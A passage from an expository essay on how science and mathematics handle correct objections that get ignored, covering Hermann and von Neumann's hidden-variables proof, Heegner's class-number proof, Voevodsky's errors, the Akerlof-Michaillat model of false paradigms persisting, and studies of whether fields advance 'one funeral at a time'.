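| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | 2.1% | −2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The last two columns differ for every kind of electron, but they have the same average. As Hermann and Bell read him, von Neumann required the columns to match for each kind separately and, because that is impossible, concluded that there are no hidden variables. But experiments measure only the whole mixture, so a hidden-variable theory only has to get the overall average right.

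### What happened to Hermann's objection

Hermann wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls with this assumption" (quoted in Mermin and Schack, *Homer nodded*, 2018). She agreed that the rule holds for a group of particles about which we know only what quantum mechanics tells us. But we have no reason to expect it to hold for a smaller group picked out by a newly discovered feature. Assuming that it does means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove.

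*Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) says that Grete Hermann seems to have been entirely ignored. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) argues from her letters that she wasn't. In 1933 she sent an early version of her essay to several leading physicists. Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read it and discussed how to reply. Weizsäcker wrote back that the mathematics alone couldn't rule out hidden variables, though he thought there were strong physical reasons to doubt them. Hermann noted with surprise that he had conceded her point. She then spent months arguing with Heisenberg about the physical reasons, and by June 1934 he had persuaded her.

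When Grete Hermann published her objection to von Neumann's proof that hidden variables were impossible in quantum mechanics, she no longer wanted anyone to look for them. She put the objection in a short section of a long treatise, which appeared in a philosophy series that few physicists read. Her four-page summary for a well-known science journal didn't mention von Neumann. The physicists who knew about the objection had little use for it, because they rejected hidden variables on other grounds.

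In 1952 David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Bell read it and concluded that something must be wrong with von Neumann's argument, but he couldn't check because von Neumann's book hadn't been translated into English. By the time Bell published his objection, physicists had a working theory of the kind the argument was supposed to rule out. When Hermann objected earlier, she could only say that such a theory might be possible.

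### Was von Neumann wrong or misread?

Bell later called the proof foolish, but Bub and Dieks think he misread it. The sum of two quantities that can't be measured together has no obvious meaning, and they argue that von Neumann used the rule about averages to define it. If so, the rule can't be false. They add that von Neumann plainly knew that individual values need not add up. He pointed out that physicists find an electron's energy from the light an atom emits, even though that energy is the sum of a part that depends on the electron's motion and a part that depends on its position.

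On their reading, von Neumann proved only that a theory with hidden variables can't represent physical quantities the way quantum mechanics does. Bohm's theory represents them differently. In it, a particle in a closed box can be at rest, yet measuring its momentum gives a nonzero value because the measurement sets the particle moving.

Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already gives the sum a meaning. Quantum mechanics represents each quantity by a mathematical object called an operator, and von Neumann assumed that adding two quantities corresponds to adding their operators. The rule about averages is then a separate claim that could fail for groups of particles that share the same hidden variables. When von Neumann discussed which assumptions would have to be given up if hidden variables existed, he named the ones about operators and never considered the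 rule about averages.

Both sides accept von Neumann's mathematics and agree that his result does not rule out Bohm's theory. Von Neumann's own statements give some support to each side. He wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say his result had done away with causality, which supports Dieks. But he also wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for hidden variables to exist, which is hard to reconcile with Bohm's theory, since it makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics.

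Some of von Neumann's readers thought his theorem proved more than it did. Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a theory like Bohm's in the 1920s, admitted after Bohm's papers came out that he had overrated the theorem. Dieks doubts that such misreadings were as common as is usually claimed, and cites several writers who had described the result more cautiously.

### Heegner and the tenth field

Heegner's problem was about factorisation. We can split 6 into primes only as 2 × 3, but if we allow numbers containing √−5, it also equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. The class number of a number field measures how far factorisation is from being unique, and it is 1 when factorisation is unique. Mathematicians knew nine fields with class number 1 among those we get by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. The nine square roots were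 √−1, √−2, √−3, √−7, √−11, √−19, √−43, √−67 and √−163. Gauss had suggested in 1801 that his tables of such cases were complete. Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved in 1934 that there was at most one more such field (Stark 2007, *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*).

In *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952), Heegner proved that there is no tenth field. Elementary arguments deal with √−1, √−2 and √−7. Heegner showed that any other field with class number 1 produces a whole-number solution of y² = 2x(x³ + 1), and that this equation has only six:

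| x | y | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | √−3 |
| −1 | 0 | √−19 |
| 1 | −2 | √−11 |
| 1 | 2 | √−67 |
| 2 | −6 | √−43 |
| 2 | 6 | √−163 |

Anyone can check that these are solutions. For example, if x is 2, the right-hand side is 4 × 9, or 36, which is 6². Showing that every such field produces a solution is much harder, and for this Heegner relied on a nineteenth-century theory of special functions that Heinrich Weber had set out in a textbook.

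Many mathematicians rejected Heegner's proof because they thought it relied on a statement that Weber had never proved. Stark calls this belief "absolutely false". Heegner used the statement only in other parts of the paper, and Bryan Birch later proved it. Heegner did, however, leave out details that readers badly needed.

Heegner was 58 when the paper came out. He had worked in electronics for many years and had always been an outsider in mathematics, and after the war he was poor and seriously ill. The paper was terse and its vocabulary outdated. One reviewer wrote in 1954 that he couldn't understand the proofs in several places. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, describes the style as amateurish and rather mystical. He adds that Weber's subject had been out of fashion for so long that by 1952 nobody knew it well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done.

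Harold Stark came across Heegner's paper in 1963, while working on his doctorate. That year, mathematicians at a conference in Boulder reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. Alan Baker and Stark then solved the problem by their own methods, in papers published in 1966 and 1967, and the new interest led people to read Heegner properly. Birch, who had also heard that the proof was wrong, first saw it in 1966. He had to read Weber before he could judge it. By the end of 1967, two years after Heegner's death, Birch was satisfied that the proof was right.

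The delay also held up other research. Heegner's paper included a way of finding rational points on elliptic curves, which number theorists study closely. Everyone could see this part was correct, but nobody realised how useful it was until Birch developed it. Mathematicians now call these points Heegner points.

### Voevodsky's two errors

Voevodsky won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. In a 2014 lecture, *Univalent Foundations*, he described two errors in his published work. One was a false lemma, important to the argument of a paper he wrote in 1992–93 on cohomology, which uses algebra to study shapes. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky found it in 1999–2000, when he gave a series of lectures and the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every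 step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and Voevodsky published the corrected argument in 2006.

Voevodsky blamed the seminars' failure to find the error on the habit of taking technical arguments by trusted authors on faith. Holding more seminars doesn't help find an error if every group skips the page that contains it.

In 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov announced a theorem about describing shapes using algebraic structures called groupoids. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument implying that the theorem was false. The two had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013. He later told Nautilus, in *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, that they had proved the difficult cases but never bothered to check the simple one, where the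 theorem fails.

Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. Simpson claimed to have a counterexample but couldn't say where the proof went wrong, so the mistake could have been in either one. Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians had enough doubts to stop using the theorem, but nobody challenged them. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky still says only that the error is "probably" in the proof of one particular lemma.

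Simpson's counterexample was much harder to check than Wang's or Heawood's. It rested on an intricate argument, so his readers had to choose between two difficult papers. By contrast, Andrei Suslin pointed to a mistake in the proof of the first lemma in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch. Mathematicians knew exactly what to repair, and by 1993 they had a new proof that replaced one paragraph of the original with 30 pages.

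### Standing, precision and need

| Who was right | Standing | Identified the faulty step? | Who needed the answer? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann, 1935 | Outsider in physics | Yes | Hardly anyone | 31 years |
| Heegner, 1952 | Outsider in mathematics | Had a proof, not an objection | Few people before the 1960s | About 15 years |
| Simpson, 1998 | Professional mathematician | No | Few, since others could avoid the theorem | 15 years |

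An objector's standing matters, but it can't explain everything. A 2011 review of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* by S. J. Patterson suggests that leading German mathematicians might have made more effort if Heegner had been an established figure. But Simpson was a professional, and he waited as long as Heegner did. Hermann was an outsider, yet some of the world's most important physicists read her essay and took it seriously.

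Hermann's case shows that pointing to the faulty step wasn't enough either. Her objection became important when people had a use for it. Bell wanted to know how Bohm's theory could exist if von Neumann was right, and Stark was working on the same problem as Heegner when he found Heegner's paper. BASF also had a use for the answer when it tested Ostwald's ammonia process. Mathematicians who doubted Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem could avoid using it, and then they had no reason to find out whether it was true.

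We know about these three people because they were eventually proved right, so we can't learn from their cases how many correct objections nobody revisited, or how many vague objections from outsiders deserved to fail.

### Why it can be reasonable to ignore objections

A scientist who investigated every challenge to an accepted result would have time for little else. We should expect most objections to be wrong, because accepted results have usually survived some checking and a new objection may have had none. Suppose a field receives 1,000 challenges, of which 10 are right, and a careful check takes a month of work. Checking them all would take 83 years. If scientists first read each challenge quickly, and reject 95% of the wrong ones but also 2 of the 10 correct ones, only about 58 need a careful check. Those checks take less than five years in total, but two correct objections are ignored.

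Trusting a good author is also sensible most of the time. Voevodsky had published about 60 papers when he confirmed the second error, so a reader who believed one chosen at random would usually have been right.

Even in Heegner's case, Patterson thinks some of the scepticism was justified. Weber and others had made mistakes in the theory that Heegner relied on. Schappacher's *On the History of Hilbert's Twelfth Problem* describes a false conjecture in the same area that went uncorrected for 14 years because of David Hilbert's authority. Mathematicians had mostly used the theory for results they could confirm in other ways, but Heegner used it to settle an open problem, so they had to find out whether it was reliable, which took Birch more than a year.

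Hermann's objection was much easier to check, since a physicist could compare it with a few pages of von Neumann's book. A field that can't investigate everything could therefore give priority to objections to a particular step, whoever makes them. Some of these will be wrong too, but they are usually quick to dismiss. For example, *Oversights in the Respective Theorems of von Neumann and Bell are Homologous* (2017) argues that Bell repeated von Neumann's mistake in his own more famous theorem by combining the results of experiments that nobody can perform together. But Bell adds only averages over the same mixture of particles, as in the bottom row of the table of electrons, and he never requires the total for each particle to be the result of another measurement.

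## Can a field stay wrong for good when a better theory is available?

Hermann, Heegner and Simpson waited between 15 and 31 years for others to accept that they were right. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a shortage of experiments slows down the weeding out of bad theories in the social sciences but doesn't prevent it. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, examined his argument with a mathematical model. They found that a field can settle permanently on the worse of two theories if its senior members slightly favour people who agree with them.

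Akerlof and Michaillat took the idea from experiments on beetles, as they explain in *Beetles* (2017), an earlier version of the paper. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour. One species always died out, but it wasn't always the same one, though the entomologists had expected the species better suited to the jar to win every time. Flour beetles eat eggs, and they eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so a species that got ahead tended to stay ahead.

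### How the model works

In the model, a share σ of senior scientists hold the better theory and the rest hold the worse one, but nobody knows which theory is better. Senior scientists train students at a steady rate, λ, and each student keeps the teacher's theory for life. When a student applies for tenure, a permanent post, a randomly chosen senior scientist makes the decision. Successful students become senior scientists, and the others leave the field.

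Unbiased evaluators look only at the quality of a candidate's research. Research built on the better theory is usually better, but luck and skill matter too, so evaluators make mistakes. They have probability α of rejecting a candidate who holds the better theory and probability β of accepting one who holds the worse theory. The power of the field is 1 − β, the probability that they reject a candidate who holds the worse theory. Akerlof and Michaillat assume that power is greater than α, so unbiased evaluators are more likely to accept a candidate who holds the better theory than one who holds the worse theory.

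Evaluators may also show homophily, a tendency to favour candidates who share their own beliefs. Its strength is ε. Evaluators who hold the better theory multiply both α and β by 1 − ε, and those who hold the worse theory multiply both by 1 + ε. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.6 and ε is 0.2. The chances of getting tenure are then:

| Evaluator | Candidate with the better theory | Candidate with the worse theory |
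|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 70% | 60% |
| Holds the better theory | 76% | 48% |
| Holds the worse theory | 64% | 72% |

When most senior scientists hold the worse theory, most candidates face an evaluator from the bottom row, where the worse theory has the advantage.

The theory whose students get tenure more often gains ground. The share of senior scientists who hold the better theory changes at the rate

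dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ)

where J(σ) is the chance of tenure for a student with the better theory minus the chance for a student with the worse one. Averaging over the evaluators gives

J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

This rises with σ, because friendly evaluators become more common as the better theory spreads. It equals zero at the threshold

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β)ε)]

If the better theory starts above the threshold, it takes over the field, and if it starts below, it dies out. The threshold matters only when power is below α + ε/(1 + ε). At or above that level, J(σ) is positive even when almost everyone holds the worse theory, so the better theory takes over from any starting point.

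### Starting with 20% or 25%

In the example, power is 0.4, which is below the safe level of 0.3 + 0.2/1.2, or about 0.47, so the field can get trapped. The threshold is ½[1 − 0.1/0.18], or about 0.22.

Suppose 20% of senior scientists hold the better theory. A student who shares it has a 20% chance of a friendly evaluator and an 80% chance of a hostile one, so the chance of tenure is 0.2 × 76% + 0.8 × 64%, or 66.4%. For a student with the worse theory, it is 0.2 × 48% + 0.8 × 72%, or 67.2%. This gap of less than one percentage point shrinks the better theory's share, so its students meet friendly evaluators even less often, and the theory eventually dies out. If it starts with 25% of the field instead, its students have a 67% chance of tenure against 66% for their rivals, and it eventually takes over.

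If nobody is biased, J(σ) is 1 − α − β, which is 0.1 here. It stays positive whatever the starting share, so the better theory always wins. Friedman was right about this case, including his point that weaker tests only delay that outcome.

Even when the better theory eventually wins, it can take a very long time. If the field stays the same size and senior scientists serve for 30 years on average, a better theory that starts with 25% of the field takes nearly 600 years to reach half. Without the bias, it takes about 210 years. If the tests had a power of 0.9 instead of 0.4, it would take less than 20 years even with the bias. A field with weak tests could therefore seem stuck for many generations even if it was on the right side of the threshold.

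A better test can also rescue a theory that is dying out. In the example, power would have to rise from 0.40 to 0.41 if the better theory still had 20% of the field, and to 0.44 if it had only 10%. The safe level of 0.47 is enough however few supporters remain, as long as there is still someone to train students in the theory.

Akerlof and Michaillat found that a field can still get trapped even if committees make the tenure decisions, or if supporters of the better theory are more biased or train more students than their rivals. According to the formula in their 2017 version, the worse theory in the example would win even among unbiased evaluators if its supporters trained over 17% more students.

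### Doctors who distrusted other people's numbers

In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis studied bloodletting, then a standard treatment for pneumonia. Akerlof and Michaillat describe how he compared two matched groups of patients, one bled during the first four days of the disease and the other between days five and nine. The death rate was 76% higher in the group bled early. An American medical journal praised the work as one of the most important of the century, but it had little effect on what doctors did.

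Louis's result is weaker evidence against bloodletting than it sounds, because he compared early bleeding with late bleeding rather than with no bleeding. Patients who died in the first four days could not have been in the late group, so some difference in death rates would have appeared even if bleeding did nothing. His result was a good reason to doubt that prompt bleeding saved lives, and to run a better test. In *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, a summary for general readers, Michaillat calls the study an early randomised controlled trial, which would make it much stronger evidence. But the original paper mentions only matched samples.

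John Hughes Bennett later provided the missing comparison. He treated 105 pneumonia patients at the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary without bloodletting, and none of them died. More than a third of pneumonia patients had died there when bloodletting was the standard treatment. Luck can't explain such a large difference, but the patients came from different periods and may have differed in other ways. Doctors mostly ignored Bennett's figures too. The historian John Harley Warner, who read the letters and reports of nineteenth-century American doctors, found that they thought it wrong to give up treatments they trusted from experience "on account of somebody else's numbers."

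The influential physician William Osler still recommended bleeding robust patients with cups or leeches in the 1909 edition of his textbook, and the advice stayed in print until at least 1942. But bloodletting had already declined greatly during the nineteenth century because doctors adopted new theories of what causes disease, as Akerlof and Michaillat noted in the 2017 version of their paper. They left this out of the 2018 paper, although it weakens the example, because doctors gave up most bloodletting without a high-power statistical test.

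Radical mastectomy is a better-documented case. In this breast cancer operation, the surgeon removes the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes along with the breast. William Halsted of Johns Hopkins introduced it in the United States in the late nineteenth century, and it left many survivors badly disabled. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic in which women who had the radical operation lived no longer than those who had much smaller ones. In 1968 surgeons still used the radical operation in 86% of breast cancer operations.

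Researchers did not begin a large randomised trial until more than ten years after Crile's paper. Many cancer surgeons opposed it, and the editor of the American Cancer Society's journal called assigning treatment at random "scientific Russian roulette." In 1981 the researchers reported that, as Crile had found, death rates did not differ between the operations. The women who had the smaller operations were in much better health.

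Surgeons had some reason to want more evidence than Crile's figures, since doctors may choose a smaller operation for patients whose cancer is less advanced. That was a reason to run the trial, but many surgeons opposed it. Akerlof and Michaillat attribute the delay to how surgeons were promoted. Senior surgeons judged trainees on how well they performed the existing operation, so evidence about whether it worked had no effect on anyone's career.

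This explanation goes further than the model. Trainees who doubted the radical operation and avoided it would have seemed less competent even to a fair examiner. In that case α is greater than the field's power, which Akerlof and Michaillat assume never happens, and the worse practice would win even without homophily. The two medical cases are therefore better evidence for the danger of judging newcomers by their skill at the accepted method than for the danger of favouring one's own side.

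Astronomy fits the model more closely, because a jump in power was followed by a change of theory. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, but it won few converts for almost a century. When an observation didn't fit the old theory, astronomers could add another small circle to a planet's path. After 1609 Galileo's telescopes revealed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were much harder to explain away, and the new theory spread rapidly.

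None of these fields stayed wrong for good, but historians could hardly find one that did, because its members would still believe the worse theory.

### Do scientists ever change their minds?

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that scientists never switch theories. Akerlof and Michaillat took it from Kuhn, who quoted Planck's remark that new truths win as their opponents die. Economists have since studied what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies, but many scientists have also changed their minds while alive. Biologists gave up the figure of 48 chromosomes almost as soon as Tjio and Levan counted 46. Kuhn wrote that few chemists hesitated more than a decade before deciding that Lavoisier's theory of combustion fitted the facts better, which is too short a time for retirements to explain the change.

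Economists have also changed their views faster than retirements alone can easily explain. According to The Economist's *Economics sometimes changes its mind*, they became more relaxed about minimum wages, inflation and public debt within a decade or two. However, mainstream economists took at least 60 years to accept that many low-wage jobs fit the theory of monopsony, which explains how a minimum wage can increase employment when employers have the power to hold wages down.

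Scientists seem to switch most readily when the evidence is clear, as it was with chromosomes and combustion. In the model, a field gets trapped only when the evidence is weak, so the assumption may be less misleading in those cases than these examples suggest.

The assumption that students always adopt their teacher's theory is still too strong, and relaxing it slightly makes a large difference. In their 2017 version, Akerlof and Michaillat let some students adopt the theory their teacher rejects. If enough of them do, the better theory gains a majority from any starting point, even though senior scientists never switch. In the example with power of 0.4, one switch per 100 students, in either direction, is enough. Recovery could still take thousands of years. So a field stays wrong for good only if nearly all students adopt their teacher's theory, but it can stay wrong for a very long time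 under much weaker conditions.

In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated scientists who could change their minds, each tracking how strongly the evidence supported two theories. The old theory was that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so solids should get lighter when burned. The other was that burning takes up oxygen, so they should get heavier. At first the simulated solids lost weight, and the group came to favour phlogiston. When the solids began to gain weight, the scientists became unsure and then switched to oxygen.

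In another simulation, Hallgren and colleagues had half the group observe how much gas the burning solids took up while the other half observed their weight. Oxygen was the better theory throughout. When the two halves told each other only what each theory predicted, those observing the gas favoured phlogiston and those observing the weight favoured oxygen. When they also told each other how strongly they supported each theory, both halves favoured oxygen. The people with the less useful evidence needed to know what the others had concluded, as well as being willing to switch.

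### Can scientists share too much?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that sharing more results can make a group of scientists less reliable. His simulated scientists are unbiased and change their minds whenever the evidence warrants it, but they can still all end up with the worse theory.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. An old drug works half the time. A new drug works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. The doctors then update their opinions using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with, and repeat the process.

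The doctors learn about the new drug only while somebody is using it. If they all decide it is worse, they stop collecting evidence and never find out they were wrong. This can easily happen because the new drug cures only one extra patient in 1,000 on average, so a batch of 1,000 results will make it look worse about 46% of the time.

If every doctor sees every result, a few unlucky batches can lead the whole group to abandon the new drug at once. If the doctors stand in a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, the bad results reach fewer people. Some doctors keep using the new drug, and their results may later persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better drug but took longer to do so. He got the same result in 2010 with a version in which people could consider any success rate instead of just two.

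Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. They found that fewer connections help only when the problem is hard and the group is small. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage was larger when each doctor treated fewer patients per round, because small batches are more often misleading.

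Larger groups gain very little from sharing less. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the ring always found the better drug, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. In medicine, few people would wait almost 100 times as long to avoid a chance of error below 1%, especially when the error would mean one fewer cure per 1,000 patients.

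Zollman had claimed that the ring does better whatever the difference between the drugs. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the connected group do better in this model, so he may be right about the direction of the effect. But they could detect no difference in most of the settings they tried. In his review of the subject, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is. He also cites several experiments in which groups searching for a good solution sometimes did better when their members saw less of one another's work.

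We can't infer from these results how much real scientists should share, because small changes to the model can reverse the answer. Rosenstock and colleagues mention a version in which some members ignore the evidence and only try to persuade the others, and well-connected groups do better in that version. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff when people choose one after another, as in an information cascade. Fewer connections can keep people responsive to new evidence, but when everyone can see all earlier choices, they notice when somebody overturns a mistake.

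Withholding results from colleagues is also a strange way to address a shortage of evidence. In Zollman's model, everyone gives up on a theory too early, and scientists can avoid this in other ways. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared having fewer connections with four alternatives, including larger groups and stronger initial opinions, and found that greater accuracy often required a lot of resources. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest demanding more data before accepting or rejecting a theory, or having some people keep testing the one that looks less promising, so that everyone can still use all the results. But people who test the unpopular theory risk wasting their time for the benefit of the field, so Zollman warns that scientists left to themselves may do too little of this testing.

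## Does a field have to wait for its old authorities to leave?

The tenure model relies on Max Planck's idea that a new truth gains acceptance only as its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Historians call this Planck's principle, which is often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time."

Planck's remark could be true for several reasons. Older scientists may be slower to accept new ideas. They may reject papers and grant applications from people who disagree with them. Or they may oppose nobody, but hold posts, money and attention that newcomers need. The remedy would depend on the reason. A field can choose other reviewers if its senior members are rejecting their critics' work, or create more posts if newcomers lack them, but it can only wait if its senior members can't change their minds.

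### Are older scientists slower to accept new theories?

Charles Darwin expected *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to influence only a few established naturalists, and he put his hopes in "young and rising naturalists". In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond checked whether he was right. According to the science blog Nintil, they found that 50 of the 67 scientists in their sample had accepted the theory within ten years. The average age was 39.6 for those who had accepted it and 48.1 for those who hadn't, but age explained less than 10% of the variation. Among those who accepted the theory, older scientists took no longer than younger ones.

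Ages varied a lot within each group, so the 8.5-year gap between the groups is smaller than it sounds. If ages in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen scientist who didn't accept the theory would be older than a randomly chosen one who did at most seven times in ten, compared with five in ten if age made no difference. Three-quarters of the sample accepted the theory within a decade, so Darwin didn't have to wait for many opponents to die. Summaries of the study disagree on the details, though. Hektoen International gives a sample of 78 and reports that age had no influence.

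Age also made little or no difference when economic historians took up cliometrics, the use of statistics and economic theory to study the past. In geology, older scientists were more eager than younger ones to accept plate tectonics. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025) suggests that the older scientists' secure jobs made it safer for them to hold an unorthodox view.

The largest study that Nintil describes, a chapter in the *Handbook of Genius*, gives Planck more support. It covers almost 4,000 scientists in 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s. Scientists younger than average were 1.6 times as likely as older ones to support the new idea. But the effect varied greatly between controversies. It was strongest for Freud's psychoanalysis, where age explained about a quarter of the variation, and it was absent in at least one dispute.

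Freud's theories are a doubtful example of a new truth. If young people favour new ideas whether or not they are right, they will help a field escape old errors but also lead it into new ones. In the 1960s some chemists believed they had found a new form of water, called polywater, which turned out not to exist. Young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in it, which is mildly reassuring.

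### What happened when leading scientists died

Comparing scientists' ages can't show whether senior people keep others out of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at who entered a field after one of its leading scientists died. They began with 12,935 eminent life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

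The economists took each paper that a star's laboratory had published in the last five years of the star's life and used a search tool to find other papers on the same subject. The tool compares keywords, titles and abstracts but ignores citations and co-authorship, so it doesn't favour the star's friends. They treated each set of similar papers as a small subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields. They left out the star's own papers, because otherwise output would have fallen automatically when the star died.

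They also needed a control group, because research topics go in and out of fashion whether or not a star dies. They matched each paper by a star who had died with others from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations. The matched papers came from laboratories headed by other stars, who were within five years of the same age and still alive. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had published a paper on yeast in *Science* in 1998. One of its matches was a paper on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. This matching produced 31,142 control subfields. Before the deaths, their output had followed much the same path as that of the subfields where a star died.

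In both groups, output typically peaked about two years before the death, or the corresponding date in the control group, and then declined. An "increase" after a star's death is therefore relative to the control group. For example, if output falls from 100 papers a year to 80 in the control subfields, but from 100 to 87 in the subfields that lost a star, the death has raised output by almost 9%.

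After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield relative to the control group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Former collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by around 5%, a change that could be due to chance. Collaborators also received 23% fewer grants, and others received 12% more. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* cites the study as showing that subfields collapse when a key scientist dies, but this is true at most of the star's collaborators.

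The extra papers were also unusually well cited. The table shows how much the output of non-collaborators changed at each level of citations, compared with all biomedical papers published in the same year:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
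| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows could be due to chance, but those in the last three are too large for that. The 38% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because few papers reach the top 1%.

### Why did outsiders stay away?

Few of the stars were in a position to block anyone directly. In the five years before they died, three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals.

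Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were simply reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. After a star scientist died, non-collaborators published 13% more papers if the star had been cited more than the median star. The increase was under 4% for less-cited stars and could have been chance.

The star's collaborators may have kept some outsiders away even after the star died. In the subfields of the most cited stars, output by non-collaborators rose by 14% if none of the star's collaborators had recently served on an NIH panel, but didn't rise if some had. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because few subfields had such collaborators and those subfields may have differed in other ways.

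The study gives little support to the idea that *old* authorities hold a field back. The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young, and was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age. Perhaps outsiders had already stopped worrying about the older stars, though the study doesn't test this.

### Did the newcomers correct anything?

Azoulay and colleagues measured changes in who published and what they cited, but did not check whether the stars had been wrong. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on recent ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield increased by 14%, while papers that cited such work did not increase. The economists warn that the new results do not necessarily contradict the old ones, and they found little sign that later authors stopped using the earlier work.

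A field can change direction without correcting its errors. Mathematicians who doubted Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem avoided it for years, which left it uncorrected. High citation counts don't show that a finding is reliable either, since psychologists kept citing findings that had failed to replicate about as often as those that had replicated.

Most of the newcomers were established scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not the new generation Planck had in mind. The star's students had usually written papers with the star, so they counted as collaborators, and collaborators published less after the star died. The study therefore provides more evidence about outsiders than about students who overturn what their teachers taught them.

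It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In a 2015 draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the published version they drew no policy conclusions and noted that a dominant figure may help a young field by giving it shared methods and assumptions.

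Their results can be reconciled with the findings about Darwin and plate tectonics. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists lose too much by ignoring a major new theory once the evidence is in, so old and young alike accept it. In everyday research no single result is so decisive, and a famous scientist's preferences have more influence over what others work on.

### Ageing fields

If senior scientists hold posts and money that newcomers need, the problem should be getting worse. According to Nintil, the average age at which researchers received their first major NIH grant rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016. Since 1994, American universities have been unable to make professors retire at 70, but the resulting fall in retirements explains only 8% of the rise in the average age of scientists since 1993. The ageing of the large baby-boom generation explains much more. Scientists also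 have more to learn before they can work independently. And the grant system may disadvantage people for being new more than for being young, since nearly 16% of applicants for a first major grant were over 55.

In May 2026 Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scientists who worked between 1960 and 2020. They measured two kinds of originality, as Steimer (2026) describes in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. A paper is novel if it combines earlier work that people don't usually cite together. It is disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the older work it built on. As scientists aged, their papers became more novel but less disruptive.

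The work they cited also got older, by about a month for each year of their careers. Pittwire (2026) reports that the paper a scientist cited most had typically come out two years before the scientist's own first paper. Cui and his colleagues also studied research groups and compared preprints with their published versions. They found that older researchers push younger ones to cite older work, both as heads of laboratories and as reviewers.

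This is the most direct evidence here that senior scientists influence what their juniors write, but the influence seems mild. The work scientists cite gets older by an average of one month for each year of their career, so someone 36 years in cites work three years older than the work a beginner cites. Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them", which is a much stronger claim than a three-year difference supports.

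Disruption is also a questionable measure of correction. After Tjio and Levan counted 46 chromosomes, an author who cited them without mentioning Painter would have raised their disruption score, while one who cited both to explain Painter's error would have lowered it. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the measure altogether. The same doubt applies to Azoulay and colleagues' finding that newcomers hadn't disrupted the stars' subfields, because they used a similar index.

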